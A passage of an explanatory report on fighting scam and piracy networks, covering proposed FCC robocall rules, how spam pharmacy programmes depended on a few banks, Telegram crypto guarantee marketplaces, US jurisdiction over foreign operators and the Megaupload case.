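The FCC now wants all carriers to do something like what Lingo agreed to. Carriers that originate calls already have to take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers, but they can decide how. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted in April, asks whether these carriers should have to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and another phone number before letting them make any calls. Customers who want to make calls in bulk would also have to explain why and give the internet address they will call from.

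Carriers would check each customer's details against documents such as company registration records and keep them for four years after the customer left. The notice lists warning signs, including a virtual office as an address, a recently created website and payment in cryptocurrency. Banks, which must run similar identity checks, supported the idea. They have an interest in it because they deal with the fraud the calls produce.

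The base penalty would be $2,500 for each illegal call. The FCC can raise or lower this "base forfeiture amount", although Mintz describes it as a minimum. The FCC rejected a fine per customer because a carrier would then owe the same for one call as for a million. At $2,500 a call, Lingo could have owed almost $25 million for the Biden calls.

In May, the FCC proposed stricter know-your-upstream-provider duties, which cover the companies that hand calls to a carrier. An FCC (2026) announcement presents the proposal as a way to root out providers that enable illegal calls. Carriers would have to get detailed information from their upstream providers, verify it, check that the providers comply with certain FCC rules, monitor their traffic and stop dealing with any that are likely sources of illegal calls. In the Blue-Grace case, RGTN would have had these duties when deciding whether to take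 calls from TheSwissXperts. For foreign scams, these checks matter more than customer vetting, because the original caller is usually a foreign company's customer.

A third proposal, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), adopted in July, covers stronger filing requirements, better ways to identify and remove bad providers, and audits. The database has more than 11,000 filings, and the FCC is concerned about bad actors entering it or coming back. Forty-nine attorneys general have sent the FCC suggestions, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

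By early December 2026, the FCC appeared to have adopted only rules from a fourth proposal, on access to phone numbers. Most of its robocall investigations have involved numbers that one company resold to another. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, internet-based phone companies now need new certifications, focused on national security, to get American numbers directly, and the rule also covers companies that already have this access.

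On November 19, the FCC also voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Mexico IP Phone shows why the FCC worries about applicants. The company allegedly tried to get numbers with a forged FCC document, and the FCC banned it in October (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*).

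### Small carriers, wrongful blocking and due process

Small carriers have good reason to worry about these rules. A national carrier can spread the cost of verification over millions of customers, while a rural one may have only a few thousand, hardly any of whom call in bulk. The Congressional Research Service puts large carriers' use of signed caller ID at over 95%, yet only about 45% of all calls are fully signed, partly because many smaller companies still use older equipment that can't handle it. Under the proposed penalty, one customer who makes 10,000 illegal calls could cost a carrier $25 million, which would bankrupt many honest carriers. The FCC has asked whether to give small carriers more time, and whether carriers that follow specified checks should have a safe harbour. A safe harbour would be sensible, because without one a carrier could take every reasonable precaution and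 still be bankrupted by a customer who lied.

Dishonest carriers cause the opposite problem. A company set up last month to pass on scam calls may have no assets, so liability of $2,500 a call threatens it no more than $500 a call threatens its customers. A House bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business. The bond would guarantee a minimum for A, the assets a regulator can reach, in the deterrence condition. It would also give the insurer behind the bond a reason to look closely at the company. Honest newcomers would pay for a bond too, but it should cost less for a company with a good record.

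When the FCC cuts a company off, everyone who uses it, not only scammers, can no longer reach most other phones. That may include a clinic that calls its patients. Cutting off service is easier to justify for a company that ignored a dozen tracebacks than for one with an incomplete form. The 14 companies that the FCC removed on September 2, 2026, were in the second group. The FCC (2026) accused them of leaving faults in their filings uncorrected and did not mention scam calls on their networks. Carriers must still connect emergency calls from a removed company, which protects its customers but would also let through a hoax call to 911.

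Customer checks can exclude people in a similar way. Someone without a fixed address or government identification might find it harder to get a phone. Carriers would also hold identity numbers for millions of people, which would attract thieves. The FCC has asked for comments on both problems. Its concern about access to affordable service applies most clearly to prepaid phones, which people can often buy with little or no identification.

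Companies also have a right to answer before the government shuts them down. The FCC sends a warning and then an order, and gives the company 14 days to respond to each before removing it from the database. These steps explain some, but not most, of the delay in the Advantage Investors case, since the FCC took 11 months to move from the warning to the order. It could move much faster and still give companies time to reply. No court is involved at this stage, and a removed company needs the FCC's permission to return, so a mistaken removal could put a small company out of business before a judge looked at it.

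Fines also raise a constitutional question. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. AT&T and Verizon cited the ruling in challenging FCC fines of $57 million and $47 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's fine in 2025 and the Second Circuit upheld Verizon's, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear both cases. The FCC's main defence was that a company can refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the Justice Department sues to collect. On that view, a company that refuses to pay a fine like the one proposed for Voxbeam can't be made to pay unless the department sues. Removal from the database doesn't depend on the department, because other carriers have to carry it out.

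## Where is a network of affiliates easiest to disrupt?

Losing a supplier hurts an operation only until it finds another. One group of phone companies was apparently back under a new name three months after the FCC told carriers to block it. The best evidence on how long a replacement takes and what it costs comes from email spam. Researchers at the University of California and elsewhere spent several years buying from the shops that spammers advertised and tracing where the money went.

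### How an affiliate programme divides the work

Most people who advertised cheap Viagra by email never handled the drugs. They were affiliates of an online pharmacy programme, which built the shop, took the payment, had a supplier (usually in India) post the drugs and dealt with complaints. The affiliates only had to bring in customers, either by sending spam from hijacked computers or by tricking search engines into ranking the shop highly. This suited both sides because the programme paid only for advertising that worked and left the hacking to others, while affiliates could switch programmes whenever they liked.

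*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) studied the internal records of three such programmes run from Russia: GlavMed and SpamIt, which had the same owner, and a rival, RX-Promotion. After the owners fell out, people on each side obtained and leaked the other's records. The researchers had placed orders with all three programmes and found all of those orders in the files, which is good evidence that the records were genuine.

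| Programme | Period | Affiliates listed | Active affiliates | Sales | Median affiliate's commission per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlavMed | January 2007 to April 2010 | 1,759 | 1,037 | $81 million | $292 |
| SpamIt | June 2007 to April 2010 | 484 | 305 | $92 million | $3,320 |
| RX-Promotion | 2010 | 415 | 415 | $12 million | $428 |

Affiliate commissions ranged from 15% to 45% of the sale, and 30–40% was most common. Of every $100 that GlavMed and SpamIt took in during 2009, about $37 went to affiliates, $18 to suppliers for drugs and postage, $10 to payment companies and $3 to refunds. That left about $33 for staff, servers, domain names, fines and profit. Only RX-Promotion's full balance sheets leaked, and they show a profit of 16% of sales over seven months.

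The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75–90% of each programme's revenue. The median GlavMed affiliate earned less than a dollar a day, so stopping one at random would barely affect the business. Removing the top three to ten affiliates would have put 25–40% of a programme's revenue at risk. However, affiliates worked under online handles and often registered several times, so an investigator without the leaked files would have struggled to identify the top ten. The programmes also competed for the best affiliates, and at least one big earner left SpamIt for RX-Promotion.

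All customer payments passed through the programme's own card accounts before any affiliate got a share. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment companies over the years, but three of them handled 84% of revenue, and almost half never processed much. With phishing kits rented by subscription, by contrast, the affiliate takes the victim's money and the operator only collects a fee.

RX-Promotion's records show how losing bank accounts could disrupt an affiliate programme. In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that the programme used to take card payments for controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. These drugs had brought in 48% of its revenue when it could take cards for them. The programme took 12 weeks to get new accounts, at banks in Azerbaijan. During that time, its sales fell, it was fined, its average commissions rose, and it lost money in at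 least one month.

### Domains, hosting and banks

Spam shops need a domain name, a web host and a bank. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues compared how hard each was to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used automated browsers to visit a sample that covered 98% of them. By grouping sites with similar pages, they identified 45 affiliate programmes selling drugs, copied software or replica luxury goods.

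The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer told them which bank had received each payment on the seller's behalf, known as the acquiring bank. The 76 purchases involved only 13 acquiring banks. When the goods are weighted by the amount of spam advertising each programme, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of them.

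| What the shop needs | Possible suppliers | Biggest supplier in the study | Replacing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | NauNet, with almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 each in bulk, almost at once |
| Web hosting | Thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked computers | Evolva, with just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
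| Card payments | A small number of banks willing to take the risk | Azerigazbank, with over 60% of payments | Days or weeks, and the old bank may keep some of the money |

A supplier with a large market share can still be easy to replace. NauNet had registered almost 40% of the domains, but a programme it refused could buy new ones cheaply elsewhere. Banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly serve the networks' shops, and the shops needed Visa or Mastercard to reach ordinary Western customers. Banks and payment companies also commonly held back about 10% of a risky seller's takings for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. The operators of GlavMed and SpamIt assumed that they might never see that money.

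The 95% figure assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, because the researchers didn't buy from every site. Their purchases supported this assumption, with only two exceptions. They used only Visa cards and left out gambling and pornography. But they kept ordering for four months after the study, and although many programmes changed banks, only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could quickly persuade the foreign banks to drop the programmes, and in some of those countries the sales may have been legal. They suggested that the American banks that issue buyers' cards could instead refuse certain kinds of payment to banks on a list. With a few test purchases, researchers could update the list faster than the programmes could open new accounts. American card issuers were already blocking some payments to gambling sites.

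The most famous action against spam targeted McColo, a web host in California. It housed servers that controlled several of the largest botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. Within about four months, spam was back near its old level because the botnet operators had moved their control servers elsewhere. The drop gave email users temporary relief, but the pharmacies lost little. Combined sales at GlavMed and SpamIt rose from $60.1 million in 2008 to $67.7 million in 2009.

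### What happened when brand owners complained

In 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines and allowed only banks with at least $100 million in equity to take on new sellers in high-risk categories. Around the same time, brand owners and card networks agreed, with help from the White House, on a faster complaints procedure. A brand owner would buy a fake product and send the evidence to the card network, which would find the acquiring bank. The bank had to deal with the seller or face fines, and could eventually lose the right to serve merchants.

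In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tested whether this worked. Over two years, they placed 429 successful orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 that sold copied software. They also got details of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

The table shows where the researchers' next purchase from the same programme went after an account fell out of use, comparing accounts that did so after a complaint with those that did so without one.

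| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) | Pharmacies after a complaint (32) | Software sellers after a complaint (16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 11% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% | 78% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% | 13% | 38% |

A programme usually lost its bank after a complaint, but most soon found another. Purchases failed only slightly more often after a complaint than without one, and with 48 accounts the difference means little. Among pharmacies, they failed less often after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). Among software sellers, the failure rate rose from 18% to 38%, but the 38% was only six of 16 accounts. The table also leaves out the cost of changing banks. A programme that left a bank would probably forfeit the money held back there, in many cases more than $1 million.

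Within a few weeks in late 2011, most of the affiliate programmes selling copied software shut. One of them, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and asked them to stop sending customers. A member of a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for copied software, and according to another post a week later, all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit one large software maker, which complained about every programme and then about each new account they opened. Any bank that took on such a customer could expect trouble within weeks. The software programmes were also easier to disrupt because 13 of them had shared just four banks.

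The complaints may not have caused all of the disruption. One of those four banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time, which may have closed some accounts anyway. But the crisis doesn't explain why the programmes then had so much trouble at other banks.

Pharmacies had more money and more room to adapt, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments were coded correctly. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, programmes began to label their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Almost half of payments were miscoded over the last eight months of the study, and close to 70% over the last two. Miscoding kept the sales going, but it breaks the card networks' rules whatever the product is, so a bank could close the account without waiting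 for a brand owner to complain.

Some pharmacies also replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil citrate, because only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. Two software programmes had already kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products and selling the rest. Other programmes tried to keep out test buyers by phoning new customers, asking for a scan of a driving licence or, in one case, demanding a prescription. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders got through after a programme started asking for photo ID.

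Payment complaints therefore worked best when someone pursued every seller in a market and kept going. Occasional complaints raised the programmes' costs but didn't shut the programmes down. A test purchase costs only tens of dollars, but pursuing every new account takes staff and access to the card networks, so few victims could organise such a campaign. A brand owner losing sales to pirates has those resources and a reason to use them. Nobody has the same incentive to act for thousands of people who have each lost a few hundred dollars to a scam.

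### Stablecoins and guarantee marketplaces

Investment scammers who run fake trading sites don't need a card account, because they can persuade victims to pay in cryptocurrency. They rely heavily on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The main one is USDT, issued by the company Tether. People can send USDT directly to each other, so there is no acquiring bank to fine and no money held back for refunds.

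Scammers still have to buy tools and launder money, and many do both in marketplaces on Telegram. *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026), a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI by Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, describes thousands of vendors selling personal data, fake investment sites and laundering services. Some also offer deepfake software.

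*Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, by the analysis firm TRM Labs, explains how the marketplace's operator makes strangers willing to trade. A vendor pays a deposit, often thousands of dollars and more for money laundering. The buyer then pays the operator, who holds the money until the vendor delivers. If the vendor cheats, the operator can compensate the buyer from the deposit. Like a spam programme, the operator collects the money and can exclude a dishonest member, but in these markets the customers are criminals too.

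The largest of these markets, Huione Guarantee, belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and handled at least $31 billion. In May 2025, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed cutting the group off from American banks. Telegram banned thousands of the market's channels soon afterwards. FinCEN's final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), came in October and forbids American financial institutions to keep correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign banks use these accounts to move dollars through the United States.

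Huione Guarantee's income fell to almost nothing after Telegram banned it. But its vendors moved to a rival, Tudou, which within about six weeks was taking in as much as Huione had, according to Elliptic data in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Telegram had also banned a third market, Xinbi, but it soon returned, and its daily takings nearly doubled between May and December 2025. At one point Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month, and the trade as a whole was bigger than before the bans, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*.

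The spam pharmacies had needed days or weeks to find a new bank, but Huione had a replacement market ready before the ban. It bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, five months before the ban, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Lawfare reports that Huione had also launched its own stablecoin, which it claimed nobody could freeze. Its payment business, Huione Pay, initially gained from the ban because Tudou's vendors kept their money there. Huione Pay's volume rose by 50% and then settled about 10% above its old level, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*.

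Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from the Chinese police, by which time its volume had fallen by about 74%. Chinese authorities had been pursuing the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they say controlled Huione, and in April they also secured the extradition of Huione's chairman. Bans and banking rules had moved vendors from one market to another, but pressure from police who could arrest the owners led the market itself to close.

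Xinbi grew as its rivals closed, and by 2026 it was handling about $35 million a day. Telegram had stopped acting against such markets, and told researchers that the markets gave Chinese users a way around their country's limits on moving money abroad. In September 2026, the United States took several actions against Xinbi at once. Reddick's *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (2026) reports that a court authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels and that the government, with Tether's cooperation, seized $52.8 million from 52 digital wallets. Xinbi handled about that much in a day and a half. Telegram also banned Xinbi, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026).

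The Treasury sanctioned Xinbi the same day, barring Americans from dealing with it and freezing any property it has under U.S. jurisdiction. The department's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* also names the companies behind SafeW, a messaging app, and XinbiPay, a digital wallet. Xinbi had started moving its users to both in about June 2025, more than a year before the sanctions. The Treasury was therefore trying to remove the replacements along with the original, much as the software maker had pursued each new bank account.

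It's too early to say whether the trade will recover again. Xinbi announced that it would move to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expects Xinbi to try to rebuild but to find it very difficult under the sanctions. Comparing volumes will also be hard, since the Treasury puts Xinbi's total trade at over $24 billion and TRM Labs puts it at over $36 billion.

RUSI's commentary argues that governments should put pressure on Tether and Telegram because all these marketplaces depend on them. Two companies make an even narrower chokepoint than the three banks of 2010. However, spam pharmacy programmes that lost Visa and tried Western Union or Bitcoin did badly because few ordinary shoppers would follow them, whereas a marketplace's customers are professionals who can learn to use another token if they have to. Telegram may be harder to replace than Tether. When Huione tried to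 move its users to another messaging app, ChatMe, few of them went.

FinCEN's rule also applies to a company that can change its name, and to payments that don't have to pass through a bank. In June 2026, FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposed extending the rule to a Cambodian company called H-Pay Service and to any "successor entity". Covering successors in advance is sensible, because otherwise every new name would need a new rule. But banks would have to work out which companies count, and that is a large job. In its action against the Prince Group, the Treasury listed 117 affiliated businesses, the vast majority of them offshore shell companies with no apparent real activity.

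### Sellers who lose their accounts by mistake

Most of these payment cut-offs happen without a trial. When a brand owner complained about a spam pharmacy, the card network and the bank decided what to do under their own contracts. A seller who loses an account may never see the evidence or get to answer it. The bank, like an internet provider facing copyright complaints, has little reason to defend a risky customer.

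A false complaint can cost an honest seller a lot of money. In a hypothetical example, an online seller of herbal remedies takes $100,000 a month in card payments, and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. If the bank closes the account after a false complaint, the seller can't take cards until it finds another bank, and the old bank still holds about $60,000 of its money. A small shop might close as a result, though a large pharmacy programme could write off the loss.

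A blacklist of banks would be cruder than the brand owners' complaints, which were aimed at particular sellers. If American card issuers refused all drug payments to a bank in Azerbaijan, they would also block any lawful chemist who used it. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal would face serious political objections, and that herbal products, which are largely unregulated, were a harder case than counterfeits.

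The evidence behind those complaints was also fairly good, because a test purchase produces a product to examine and a bank record of who received the money. Such evidence is much less prone to error than an IP address. Telegram's argument about capital controls raises a fairer worry, since some people using these marketplaces may only want to move their own savings out of China. Robinson answers that Xinbi exists almost entirely to serve scammers. If so, closing the market is justified, but someone whose savings were in a frozen wallet would still need a way to get them back.

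Public measures give the target more protection but take longer. FinCEN published its case against Huione in May 2025 and didn't finish the rule until October, long after the vendors had moved. Sanctions, however, take effect immediately, and the target can only petition for removal afterwards. Banks and other companies can owe penalties for breaking sanctions by accident, so they have reason to avoid anyone who looks connected to a sanctioned party.

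Card networks could keep most of the speed and still treat sellers more fairly. A bank could suspend the account as soon as it received a test purchase, send the seller the evidence and allow a week or two for a reply. If the complaint was wrong, the bank would reopen the account and release the money. An honest seller could reply with an invoice from the manufacturer, and a counterfeiter would gain little from the delay because it couldn't take payments in the meantime.

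## How far can courts reach operators based abroad?

A card network can close an account without knowing who owns it, but a court normally needs a defendant. Suppose the driver who lost $400 to a toll scam sues the seller of the phishing kit, who lives in another country and uses a false name. The statute may not cover what the seller did abroad. The court may have no power over the seller, or the seller may never get proper notice of the suit. Even if the driver wins, a foreign court may refuse to enforce the judgment, and the driver would then collect nothing.

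### RICO and injuries abroad

Courts presume that an American statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption to RICO in *RJR Nabisco Inc v European Community* (2016). The European Community and 26 of its member states had sued RJR Nabisco, alleging a money-laundering scheme in which drug traffickers sold narcotics in Europe for euros, and the money passed through black-market brokers and cigarette importers to pay for large shipments of RJR cigarettes.

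In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), all seven justices who took part agreed that RICO's prohibitions can cover a pattern of crimes committed abroad, provided that the statute behind each crime applies abroad. The enterprise must also affect American commerce. But the Court held, by four votes to three, that a private plaintiff must show a domestic injury. The European Community had given up its claims for injuries in the United States, so it lost. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought victims should be able to sue wherever the prohibitions apply. The government can still bring RICO cases over foreign conduct (Howe, 2016, *In the end, RJR prevails in European Community's RICO lawsuit*).

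The driver should pass this test easily, because the text message arrived on an American phone and the money left an American account. A Canadian who paid the same fake toll from home would have a harder case.

A plaintiff who lives abroad can still suffer a domestic injury. In *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023), Smagin, who lived in Russia, had won an arbitration in London against Yegiazaryan, who lived in California. Smagin got a California court to turn the award into a judgment, and alleged that Yegiazaryan then used wire fraud and other crimes to avoid paying it. The Supreme Court rejected a rule that places every injury where the plaintiff lives. Courts must instead consider the nature of the injury, the racketeering that caused it, and the aims and effects of that racketeering. The alleged injury was domestic because conduct in or directed from California had kept Smagin from using his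 California judgment.

*Smagin* also gives a plaintiff a second claim against a defendant who evades a judgment by hiding money in the United States, but this claim poses no risk to an operator with no assets there.

### Power over someone who has never visited

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, or power over the particular defendant. For someone abroad, this usually depends on whether they deliberately aimed their conduct at the United States. Under Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff with a federal claim can rely on the defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state's courts could hear the case.

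Two piracy cases from the Ninth Circuit show that a foreign site's share of American visitors doesn't settle whether a US court can hear a claim against its operators. In *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), the court refused to hear a claim against the Polish operator of a pornography site, although almost a fifth of its visitors were American. The site served the whole world, and little about it was aimed at Americans. In *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), the court allowed a claim to proceed against the operators of a Hong Kong-based site, although less than 5% of its visitors were in the United States. The operators had rented servers in Utah and paid for a service that made pages load faster in North America.

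A seller whose kit imitates American toll agencies would struggle to deny targeting Americans. One who offers hundreds of templates for dozens of countries has a slightly better argument, but the E-ZPass template is useful only in the United States.

### Notice by email and judgment by default

The usual way to notify a defendant abroad is through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which a government office in the defendant's country delivers the papers. This can take months and requires the defendant's address. Rule 4(f)(3) lets a judge approve another method if no international agreement prohibits it.

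In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved service by email on a Costa Rican gambling business that gave an email address as its preferred contact. It also held that a plaintiff need not try every other method of service first. Courts still disagree about whether plaintiffs can serve defendants by email in countries such as China, which objected to service by post under the Hague Service Convention. In a 2022 case about counterfeit Baby Shark goods, a New York federal judge held that China's objection also ruled out email. The convention doesn't apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so an anonymous defendant can be easier to serve.

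The plaintiff can begin with a John Doe suit, as the record labels did against file sharers, and then subpoena records from the seller's American registrar, web host or payment company. The name in those records is often false, but the email address usually works because the seller needs it to run the business, and a judge may let the plaintiff serve the seller by email.

If an operator does not defend the case, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. Record labels got one against Tofig Kurbanov, the Russian operator of two sites that extracted music from YouTube videos. Kurbanov disputed the American court's jurisdiction over him, lost on appeal in 2020, and stopped taking part. The judge awarded statutory damages of $51,250 for each of 1,618 recordings, or about $82.9 million.

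### Why foreign courts refuse to collect

An American judgment has no automatic force in another country. The plaintiff has to ask a local court to recognise it, and that court applies its own rules on jurisdiction, notice and public policy. English courts, for example, generally won't enforce an American judgment against someone who was not in the United States when the case began and didn't agree to its courts' authority. That rule would defeat most default judgments against operators in England.

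Treble damages are harder to enforce abroad, because many countries regard them as a punishment that a private person should not collect. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a response to American antitrust suits, forbids courts to enforce a judgment that multiplies compensation. In *Lewis v Eliades* (2003), the English Court of Appeal held that this bars the whole multiplied award, including the part that covers the actual loss. A British defendant who has already paid can sue to recover the excess. Germany's highest civil court was more flexible in 1992, when it enforced the compensation in a California judgment but refused the punitive damages.

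The driver with a $1,200 RICO award might therefore collect nothing in England, while a $400 award for ordinary fraud would at least avoid the 1980 Act. RICO's treble damages, its main attraction, can thus hurt a plaintiff who expects to collect abroad.

These refusals protect ordinary people as well as scammers. Few Americans would want their own courts to enforce an $82.9 million foreign judgment from a court that had heard only one side. But the refusals also let an operator keep nearly everything by staying at home and ignoring the suit, unless the court hearing it can act on something within its own jurisdiction.

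### Orders that work without the defendant

Operators abroad often depend on American companies. Verisign, which runs the registry for all .com addresses, is in Virginia, so a court there can have a domain name transferred even if the owner is beyond its reach. A federal cybersquatting law lets trademark owners sue the domain name itself if they can't find its owner or get jurisdiction over them. A toll agency could use this law against a fake .com address that contains the agency's brand.

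To reach other companies, the plaintiff usually relies on an injunction against the absent operator. Under Rule 65(d)(2), the injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, and only once they have actual notice of the order. A company that merely does business with the operator isn't bound just because the plaintiff sends it a copy.

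It is hard to decide when providing an ordinary service becomes active participation. In 2015, an unknown person launched a copy of Grooveshark, a music site that had just closed after a lawsuit. The labels got a court order against the operator, but the site moved to a new domain each time it lost one. It kept using Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack. A New York judge held that the order bound Cloudflare because it knew about the order and was still helping people reach the site.

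In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), by contrast, the Seventh Circuit refused to bind the website Ripoff Report to an order against two people who had posted defamatory comments there. The site's managers had done nothing since the order, and the court did not consider inaction to be participation. But Ripoff Report, like Cloudflare, was still providing its service, so the better distinction may be that Cloudflare was serving the wrongdoer's whole business, while Ripoff Report was hosting a few old posts.

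Some plaintiffs have asked for far more. In 2022, Israeli film and television companies won default judgments against three streaming sites, with orders requiring every American internet provider to block the sites. That requirement was dropped after technology companies objected. The rule gives little support to such an order, since a provider whose customers visit a site isn't working with the site's operator.

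Even a valid order may achieve little against a determined operator. In 2017 the American Chemical Society won a $4.8 million default judgment against Sci-Hub, a site that offers free copies of research papers and whose founder lives outside the United States. The order covered domain registrars, web hosts and search engines in active concert with the site. Sci-Hub lost several domains but moved to others and stayed online.

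### Megaupload

American authorities took Megaupload offline in a day, but have spent almost 15 years trying to bring its founder to trial. Megaupload stored files for users, who could share links to them. Prosecutors allege that its managers designed it for sharing pirated films and music. The business reportedly accounted for 4% of global internet traffic at one point. It allegedly earned more than $175 million and cost copyright owners over $500 million.

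In January 2012, a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, and several colleagues, and it expanded the indictment in February. The charges include criminal copyright infringement, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit racketeering, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The racketeering count lets prosecutors present the staff, companies and websites as one organisation, which they call the "Mega Conspiracy".

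American agents seized Megaupload's domain names and shut off servers it rented in Virginia, while police in New Zealand raided Dotcom's mansion at the FBI's request. Lawful users also lost their files, including Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio and spent years asking the court to return his videos.

Extraditing Dotcom has been harder than reaching the servers. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that he was eligible for extradition on 12 of the 13 charges, and the justice minister ordered his surrender in August 2024. The High Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, and the Court of Appeal of New Zealand did the same in July 2026 in *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026). Pal (2026) reported in *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand* that he was still on bail at the time. He has since applied to the Supreme Court for permission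 to appeal, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026).

His colleagues' cases ended sooner.

| Defendant | Role in the business | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Dotcom | Founder; 68% owner | Still fighting extradition |
| Mathias Ortmann | Technical chief; 25% owner | Pleaded guilty in New Zealand; two years and seven months |
| Bram van der Kolk | Head programmer; 2.5% owner | Pleaded guilty in New Zealand; two years and six months |
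| Andrus Nomm | Alleged co-conspirator, arrested in the Netherlands | Pleaded guilty in the United States; a year and a day |
| Finn Batato | Marketing chief | The US withdrew its request; he died in 2022 |

The United States dropped its extradition request for Ortmann and van der Kolk in a deal in which they admitted equivalent New Zealand offences. The judge started from a sentence of at least ten years for each man and reduced it by 75%, partly because they gave up over NZ$10 million and helped the American prosecutors. They handed over computers that encryption and litigation had kept inaccessible since 2012, and swore that Megaupload's claim to be a neutral storage service was part of the fraud. The long extradition fight therefore produced convictions, money and evidence, but not the trial prosecutors wanted.

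Dotcom asked for the same treatment, but the police refused to charge him in New Zealand. His lawyer's strongest argument was the gap in sentences. An American expert had told the minister that Dotcom faced between 30 and 150 years, while the minister thought equivalent New Zealand offences would bring 12 to 15. The minister accepted that the difference was substantial but found the likely sentence not disproportionately severe for fraud on this scale. Recent American cases suggest the expert may have overestimated the sentence. One man who ran an illegal streaming business got five and a half years in 2023, although the sentencing guidelines apparently pointed to 24 to 30. The Court of Appeal gave these cases little weight because it had no expert help with them and the minister hadn't had them when making the decision.

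Dotcom also tried to use *Cox v. Sony*, the March 2026 ruling that a company is liable for contributory copyright infringement only if it intended its users to infringe. He asked for an adjournment because of the ruling the day before the appeal hearing in April. The judges noted that he had been tweeting about it since March 27, called his explanation misleading and raised his costs (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *One more appeal to go for Dotcom*). *Cox* may not help him much at trial either, since prosecutors say he designed the service for infringement.

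### Did closing Megaupload help film sales?

*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared digital film revenue in 12 countries before and after the shutdown of Megaupload. Revenue rose most where the site had been most popular, as expected if it had been replacing legal sales. Danaher and Smith estimated that the shutdown increased the studios' digital sales and rentals by 6.5% to 8.5%. This comparison is better than a simple before-and-after count because digital film sales were already growing, but the study covered only a few months.

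The shutdown brought no such general benefit to cinemas. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, found that only big blockbusters earned more afterwards, and that some medium-sized releases earned less. They suggest that people who watch pirated copies tell others about a film, and that this word of mouth matters less for a film that already has a huge advertising budget. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a pirated copy competes more directly with a paid download than with a trip to the cinema.

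### Court-ordered blocking in Britain and Europe

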